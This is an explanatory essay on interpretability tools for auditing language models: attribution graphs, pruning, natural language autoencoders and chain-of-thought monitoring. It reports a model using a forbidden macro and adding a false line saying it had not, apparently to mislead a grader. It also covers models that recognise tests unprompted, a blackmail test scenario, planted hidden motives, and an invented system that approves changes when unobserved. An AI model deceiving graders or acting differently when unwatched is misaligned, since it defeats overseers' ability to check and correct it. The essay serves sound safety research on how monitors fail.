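Here the complete graph is the least useful of the three. It omits nothing, but because the reader struggles to follow it, a clean report lowers the probability of danger only from 20 to 17.5 percent. The medium graph is the most useful, although the auditor would still miss the path in 70 percent of the dangerous models. With other figures, a different size would be best. A clearly labeled path might be easy to notice among 150 nodes, and a pruning rule that kept rare but dangerous causes could make the smallest graph the most informative. Letting readers open and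 close parts of the graph might also help.

The two ways of missing the path need different remedies. A second auditor with the same graph, or a program that searches it for particular kinds of path, might find the path if clutter hid it, but not if pruning removed it. However, people who saw the pruned fault trees at least had a branch called "all other problems" to remind them that something was missing. A complete graph has no such branch, so an auditor who finds nothing in it may believe the probability of danger is zero.

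## What is cut when a model's computation becomes a readable graph?

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published circuit tracing, a method that draws part of the causal graph behind a language model's answer. Nobody can yet draw the complete graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains each step of the method and describes many of its failures, so readers can follow what is left out along the way.

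Each attribution graph explains one token (a word or part of a word) that the model produced in response to one prompt, and someone must choose both before tracing starts. The choice of token matters because a model can select a word well before writing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When the model ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", features for that word were already active at the line break before the second line. Similarly, if a software-review system writes a paragraph of reasons before the word "approve", a graph of that word may mostly show how that paragraph led to it.

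### A stand-in for the model

Haiku and similar models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with artificial neurons. A single neuron often does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features. The training penalises the transcoder for inaccurate imitation and for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

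Swapping the transcoder in for the MLP layers produces what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easy ones.)

That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's at every point and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But the corrections guarantee this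 match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can label it. It resembles the "all other problems" branch of the fault trees, except that its influence is measurable. Error nodes can dominate a graph when the prompt is unusual. In one case, a user disguised a request for a password-finding program with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They note that the transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual material. Attempts to trick a model often use unusual text like this, so auditors may get the least informative graphs for the prompts that worry them most.

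The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it also leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph indicated that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to text following "(b)". It showed that information had moved from the right option to the answer, but not how the model knew which option was right. They say this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases. Suppose that signs that a reviewer was absent made a software-review system attend less to a failed test. The graph would show that the test result contributed little to the approval, but not why.

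The transcoder can also skip a step. Suppose a system infers from the late hour that nobody will check its decision, and therefore approves a change. A transcoder could reproduce the system's activity with one arrow from "late hour" to "approve", and the worrying inference would be missing before any pruning began. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a tiny hand-built network that checks in two steps whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The transcoder reproduced the network's activity for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-step features. Training favors this shortcut because it penalizes activating another feature but barely penalizes letting an active feature write to more layers.

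The evidence from real models is less direct. In graphs of Google's Gemma 2 made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers. The contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers in graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer. In a discussion of these results, one commenter argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. An auditor might disagree, since "late hour" and "nobody will check" would probably affect her verdict differently even if they always occurred together.

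Researchers can avoid the transcoder by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that the neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from one common extraction method. Using neurons removes one approximation, but a person still cannot read a graph of every neuron.

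### How the pruning works

In an attribution graph, the size of an arrow is the activation of its source feature multiplied by the strength of the connection. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues use a program to prune the graph.

The program first drops the minus signs, so an arrow that works against a token counts as much as an equally strong one that supports it. It then converts the arrows entering each node into shares of their total. If "approve" receives 6 from one feature and −2 from another, their shares are 75 and 25 percent. If a third feature supplies half the input of the 75 percent feature and has no other route to the output, its influence is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent. To do this for every route at once, the program puts the shares in a matrix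 *A* and calculates *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

Next, the program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and deletes the rest. It then prunes the arrows between these nodes in a similar way, keeping about 98 percent of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary and set them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph manageable.

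With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 percent. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, far more than the few hundred at which people in the graph-reading experiments struggled to follow the graph.

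Ameisen and colleagues show how different thresholds change the graph for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from error nodes and deleted nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
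| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 137 nodes to 236 raises the score by only 0.04. Because the score doesn't depend on what the nodes represent, the extra 99 would seem hardly worth reading even if they concerned a plan to deceive the user rather than punctuation.

### A minor path that decides another case

The size of an arrow depends on how active a feature is on the audited prompt, so a strong connection can look unimportant if the feature is barely active there. In this invented example, a software-review system approves a change if the arrows from four features to "approve" add up to more than 5.

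| Feature | Connection strength | Activation, audited request | Contribution, audited request | Activation, second request | Contribution, second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change passed its tests | 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The author has a good record | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The change is small | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Nobody will check the output | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
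| Total | | | 10.0 | | 10.0 |

The system approves both requests with the same score. On the audited request, the tests and the author's record supply 80 percent of the total, so the default threshold keeps those two features and deletes the others. A 95 percent threshold would also keep the size of the change but still delete the fourth feature. On the second request, the tests failed and the fourth feature supplies 75 percent of the total. Without that feature, the score would be 2.5 and the system would reject the change.

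The auditor's graph is accurate for the request she chose, but she gets no warning from it about the second request, even though the deleted feature has the strongest connection of the four. If that feature's activation had been exactly zero on the audited request, it would have been missing even from the unpruned graph, because attribution graphs include only active features by default.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this limitation when they studied why models make up facts. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, the researchers needed to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph left out inactive features. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

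An auditor could rank connections by strength alone, which would put the fourth feature first. (In real models, part of a connection's strength also depends on the prompt, through attention.) Ameisen and colleagues explored such "global weights" but found many strong connections that have no effect in practice because they link features that are never active together. They filtered these out by accounting for how often the two features are active at the same time. This made the results much easier to interpret, but, like any ranking by average effect, it would also move a rare cause back down the list.

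### Groups, labels and published cases

The pruned graphs are still too complicated for most readers, so researchers sort related features into groups by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

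The researchers choose how to group features partly according to the claim they want to illustrate. None of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. Their Michael Jordan group includes features for other celebrities and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They include such features if some aspect of them is relevant to the prompt.

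*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes software that groups features by how they respond to related prompts, with little human supervision. On two graphs about capital cities, the simplified versions averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 on a stricter score for explaining whole routes from the prompt to the output. Software like this would give researchers less freedom to choose groups that fit a claim, although someone still has to choose the prompts.

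The published diagrams usually show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain, because they often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as the one that detects that a prompt is a maths problem. They suggest that future methods might leave out whatever is common to a family of prompts. This would make sense when explaining how a model adds 36 and 59, but in an audit it would remove a constant tendency to keep decisions away from human reviewers, as the contrastive explanations did.

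Labeling is another form of selection, because a short name has to stand for everything that activates a feature. Addition features are unusually easy to check, since researchers can test them on every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues say they made numerous mistakes when they relied on text examples. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for features related to refusing requests, which are harder to test exhaustively.

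Finally, researchers choose which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from these successes and are, in their words, "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

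This selection does little harm to the paper's main claims, which are that certain mechanisms exist, but it matters to an auditor who wants evidence that a dangerous mechanism is absent. The method tends to fail when the important computation happens in attention or when the prompt is unusual. If she reads twenty clear graphs and finds nothing alarming, she has learned only about the kinds of computation that produce clear graphs. She would also need to know how many prompts the researchers tried and what the failures had in common.

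### When simplified models meet new inputs

The worked example assumes that a deleted cause can become important on another input, and there is experimental evidence that simplified versions of real networks fail in this way. In an early experiment, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024) trained small language models to choose the right closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. They then compressed the numbers that control attention in one layer, keeping only the few dimensions along which those numbers varied most.

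With four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100 percent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. A different simplification, which forced the layer to attend only to its highest-scoring position, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A person who studied the simplified versions would therefore have underestimated the original's abilities on new patterns and overestimated them on deeper nesting.

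Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, where simplifying a single component reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and as little as 61 percent on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap, so new inputs do not always expose the problem. One explanation they suggest is that simplification preserves the features a model represents most strongly and loses weaker ones that matter only in unfamiliar situations.

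These experiments compressed parts of a network rather than pruning a graph. Evidence about pruning comes from models built to be easy to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their connections set to zero, then pruned them to find the small circuit responsible for each task. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results and tested whether such circuits match what the models do.

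In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these sentences by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second. The full model scored 89 percent on these sentences and 81 percent on same-gender sentences, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 produced a circuit that did well enough on the original task. Many of those circuits used only the second name and failed completely when both people had the same gender.

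An auditor with one of these circuits would have a small, readable and well-tested explanation of something the model does not do. Other results were also worrying. Some nodes functioned differently in the circuit than in the full model. When Drori changed the task to a meaningless one, in which the sentence had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The ordinary version of the task needed about 10 nodes, so the meaningless one was at least harder to fit.

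Drori's pruning method searches directly for a small set of nodes that performs the task well, so it may find a solution the model never used. Anthropic's program instead ranks nodes by their influence. Drori therefore expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, but says someone should check, especially for graphs that lead to wrong predictions about new prompts.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

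Drori's pruning runs gave different circuits for the same task, and the problem may be more general. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards for a good explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to examine every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

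In this network, 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test. On average, each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Most were incompatible with one another. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four tasks.

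The researchers could not count every circuit in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the options to a single explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a different account just because it has one more node.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which have much more varied tasks. Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical defence that if an explanation predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, it may not matter that other explanations exist. Physicists, for instance, use two mathematical versions of classical mechanics that give identical predictions.

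In an audit, a developer could pick the most reassuring of several circuits that pass the same test, just as it could pick among ranking methods. An auditor could ask how many other circuits also pass.

### Does the graph survive a change of settings?

An auditor can also check whether a graph depends on the pruning threshold. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same attribution graph with several combinations of thresholds and counts how often each arrow survives. The arrows that survive every time form a "consensus circuit". Parekh tested the method on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with short prompts about capitals, arithmetic and trivia.

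One analysis produced graphs at three settings, from strict to loose, and each looser graph contained every arrow in the stricter ones. Only 2.5 percent of the arrows appeared in all three graphs, and 73 percent appeared only in the loosest. Because the graphs were nested, the 2.5 percent figure measures only how much smaller the strictest graph was than the loosest.

A better test used nine settings that cut nodes heavily and arrows lightly, or the reverse. On average, only about a third of the arrows found in either of two graphs made with different settings appeared in both. Two auditors who read different graphs of the same computation would therefore see considerably different sets of connections.

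The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of all the graphs combined, but kept 81 percent of the total arrow strength in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama. They also affected the models' output. Parekh copied the activity of the consensus nodes from one prompt to another with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Across 20 prompts, the shift was 57 percent as large as when Parekh copied all the nodes from the combined graphs. Copying the same number of random nodes produced a shift 20 percent as large.

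Comparing graphs made with different settings is a useful check on claims about causes. If a supposed mechanism disappears when the threshold changes slightly, the auditor should be cautious about it. The check is much less useful for finding omitted dangers, because every setting can favour strong arrows. In a test with 25 settings, arrows that appeared in every graph were about 70 times stronger on average than arrows that appeared in only one. Parekh classifies arrows that appear in fewer than half the graphs as "noise" and recommends rejecting them. These would probably include the path in the worked example that supplied 5 percent of the score.

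### Deleted causes that cancel out

A natural way to test a pruned graph is to switch off everything it omits and see whether the output stays the same. A researcher commenting on Drori's post warned that this can be misleading, because the nodes switched off may be important but cancel each other out. The researcher wrote that in a very large graph, one can get almost any result with very few nodes by choosing the right set to switch off.

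Suppose three features affect the software-review system's score for "approve". Passing the tests adds 6, signs that nobody will check add 8, and a risk to payments subtracts 8. The total is 6, which is above the threshold of 5, so the system approves the change. Switching off the last two features leaves the score at 6, so a circuit containing only the test feature looks perfect.

| Features switched off | Score | Decision |
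|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Approve |
| Both omitted features | 6 | Approve |
| Only the risk to payments | 14 | Approve |
| Only the signs that nobody will check | −2 | Refuse |

The last row shows that the system approved only because there was no checking; otherwise, the risk to payments would have led it to refuse. The commenter proposed testing circuits by switching off different subsets of the omitted nodes, either at random or with a program that searches for the subset that makes the circuit perform worst. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever subset the program finds.

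The search program needs limits, because it might also break a good circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group makes it use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor the deletions to each one. The group works on a different method for dividing up a network's computation, and nobody in the discussion reported trying this advice on attribution graphs.

Anthropic's pruning program partly protects against this problem because it ignores minus signs, so it would rank the two cancelling features above the tests. But the protection could disappear if someone later merged the two features into a group called "circumstances of the request" and reported its total effect, which is zero. Ameisen and colleagues generally avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign.

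### What interventions can confirm

The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

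This result would be hard to explain if the Texas step existed only in the replacement model. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of these changes, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

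Some of the agreement is almost guaranteed, though, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. If the graph has a direct arrow from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost certainly weaken the second. The real test is whether the effects continue along the path to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement and original models responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They also often had to push features well below zero, rather than just switch them off, to change the model's answer. They suspect that even when they identify a mechanism correctly, their experiments capture only part of it.

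As with the four-path display, though, experiments on the causes shown cannot reveal a cause that was left out. In the worked example with two requests, suppressing the test feature would lower the score from 10 to 5, as the auditor's graph predicts, whether or not the system also responded to signs that nobody would be checking.

The auditor could then test the two features that the graph omits by switching them off. On the audited request, the score would be 9.5 without the fourth feature, 8.5 without the third and 8 without both. The system would approve the change every time, so even a search for the most damaging subset would find nothing wrong. On the second request, switching off both would reduce the score from 10 to 1. The auditor therefore has to vary the requests as well as the features she switches off, and at least one request has to activate the path she is worried about.

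## What is lost when the explanation is written in prose?

Even a pruned attribution graph takes training to read, so an auditor may prefer an explanation in ordinary sentences. In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that writes them, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the studied model's internal state at one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original numbers from the description alone.

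Nobody knows what an activation means, so there is no answer key for the descriptions. Instead, a description counts as good if the second model, the reconstructor, can recover the activation from it. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of that average error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

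Without preparation, a verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. To prepare it, the researchers cut off passages at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the summary. The reconstructions then scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

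The summaries introduced a selection rule before the main training began. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activation, and chose features for their value in predicting the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings also persisted through the later training.

### Is 0.7 most of what matters?

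A description that scores 0.7 captures 70 percent of the variance in the activation, but not necessarily 70 percent of what an auditor needs to know. Variance measures how much the numbers differ, and a small difference can matter a great deal. Suppose that when a software-review system is about to approve a change, 45 percent of the variance in its activation concerns the programming language and topic, 30 percent the wording of the request, 23 percent the test results and 2 percent signs that nobody will check the output. A description that perfectly captured only the first two would score 0.75. Adding the test results would raise the score to 0.98, while adding the signs that nobody will check would raise it only to 0.77. When space is limited, training therefore favours including the test results.

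The published scores are also averages over a large collection of text, about 95 percent of which resembles general pretraining data. If the 2 percent component were active at one token in a thousand, always omitting it would lower the average by about 0.00002.

The reconstructor can even recover information that the auditor never reads. Suppose requests sent late at night usually activate the system's representation of being unobserved. If the description mentions only the late hour, the reconstructor may also recover that representation, because it has learned that the two usually occur together. The description then gets credit for information it omits, although an auditor who has not learned this association reads only about the hour.

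Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that the descriptions became more informative during training. Performance improved, though sometimes only slightly, on all five tests in which they knew what information the activation should contain. On one, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. This NLA explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result is another reason not to treat variance explained as a measure of useful content.

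The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. A harder problem is that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, and the researchers are uncertain whether an NLA would detect it.

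### What did the descriptions reveal in audits?

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but the NLA descriptions referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it.

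The tool also produced evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports signs of this on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The figure was 16 percent in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations on claude.ai, it was under 1 percent.

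To get these figures, the researchers read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of them referred to a test. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real use. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real. The percentages are useful mainly for comparing tests, since a figure of 20 percent does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

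In one scenario, where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude stated in its reasoning. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. If signs of awareness were readable at 20 tokens out of 3,000, the sample would have only about a 29 percent chance of including at least one of them. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's written suspicion did not mention it. Reading every description is impractical because the tool writes hundreds of tokens about each token. Beyond about ten thousand tokens, someone has to choose which passages to examine.

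The layer an NLA is trained on also affects what its explanations leave out. In a model with a hidden motive that researchers had planted, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network included the motive, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through included only some of the behaviours it caused. AI auditors without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the earlier-layer NLA, compared with less than 3 percent without an NLA.

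### False details and repeated themes

Besides omitting information, many descriptions contain false statements. Given text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a specific source that was not in the text. In another case, it attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contained nothing similar. False statements about the prompt remained about equally common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

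Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and give little weight to individual details. They also try to confirm important findings by other methods.

Ignoring claims that appear at only one token is sensible when most of them are wrong, but it also selects against causes that are specific and brief. An NLA might mention the theme "routine review of a software change" at every token, but the detail "nobody will check this output" only once, just before the decision. Suppose it makes 100 claims that appear at only one token, and 30 of them are true, including that detail. An auditor who ignores all 100 avoids 70 false claims but misses the one that would have changed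 her verdict. Parekh's advice to reject arrows that appear in fewer than half of a model's attribution graphs has the same drawback.

In one of Anthropic's cases, the interpretation depended on whether a reference was repeated. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. But the absence of earlier references is good evidence against a plan only if the NLA would probably have detected one.

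The evidence for relying on repetition also comes from claims about the prompt, which researchers can check against the text. They cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way, so it is unknown whether repetition is as good a guide there. An auditor could run an experiment to test an alarming claim that appears only once, even if it is probably false. This would take more time, but the claim would not be discarded just because it was not repeated.

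### Can a reader predict what the model will do?

An explanation that identifies a real cause should help a reader predict what happens when that cause changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to test NLAs and two other tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses. The investigator then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those responses.

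In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that produced random numbers. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had caused the mistake, although they didn't affect what the code did.

The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. Another AI model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. Some predictors saw only the conversation and the edit, while others could also consult a tool that lists active features, a tool that answers questions about activations, or an NLA.

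None of the tools helped the predictor tell which edits to Gemma's prompts mattered. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random edit that mattered above a random edit that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor and 1,294 edits, the score was 0.814 without a tool, 0.808 with the NLA, and 0.810 and 0.812 with the other two tools. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, the NLA lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

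The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 edits that changed the model's behaviour. The passages the predictor chose to read stated the causal connection in only 3 cases (0.6 percent), and reading the descriptions of every token would have raised this to just 1.2 percent. An attribution graph has arrows showing these connections, even if some are missing or wrong, while a list of what was active at a token leaves the reader to guess which items mattered.

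When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was "this edit will have no effect" more than 80 percent of the time. As a result, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that made no difference but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did. The two changes nearly cancel out in an overall score. For an auditor, the drop probably matters more, because it means overlooking real causes.

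In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Without the NLA, the predictor identified this source and answered correctly. The NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so when given them the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to the name being well known.

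These results are compatible with the NLA's success with the planted motive. A planted motive can show up as a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it conspicuous. The natural causes were ordinary parts of the prompt, and it was hard to tell which one had an effect. A system that responds to the late hour of a request would be more like the second case. However, the test covered only causes that researchers could change by editing a prompt, and few of them related to safety. In addition, the predictors were AI models, so people might use the tools better or worse.

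NLAs could still help suggest ideas to test, which is how Anthropic recommends using them, but Karvonen and colleagues questioned this use too. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to older Claude models, withheld the causes that the tool had helped to find, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the models named the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The tool may be more valuable when an auditor does not yet know which of many thousands of conversations contains something strange.

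### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor a prose explanation without special tools. But training determines what the model writes, and the text can omit a decisive cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 background instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

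The NLA descriptions did mention the reward. To test whether this was a real cause, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activation, and applied that change to the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. (The original behaviour was fragile, and small changes to the prompt could make it disappear.)

Written reasoning may become less complete as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out the steps, and that some kinds of later training make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expects the abilities to make more capable models harder to monitor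 through their written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the government institute's tests of new models and concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

This is one reason Anthropic has changed its research priorities. Its interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already bases monitors of deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

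Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not recover what a prose explanation leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted the behaviour just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model could draw on private knowledge of its own workings.

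### When another model summarises the reasoning

Written reasoning can run to thousands of words, so an auditor may read a summary of it, often written by another AI model. Causes are then selected twice, once when the model writes its reasoning and again when that reasoning is summarized. If a dangerous model writes down the relevant cause half the time, and the summary keeps it in half of those cases, the auditor sees it only 25 percent of the time, however carefully she reads.

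Summaries can also make a limited finding sound general. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

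For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with ones written by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

Asking for accuracy often made the problem worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

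| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied widely. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts overall. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether conclusions went beyond the source, not whether the broader conclusions were justified.

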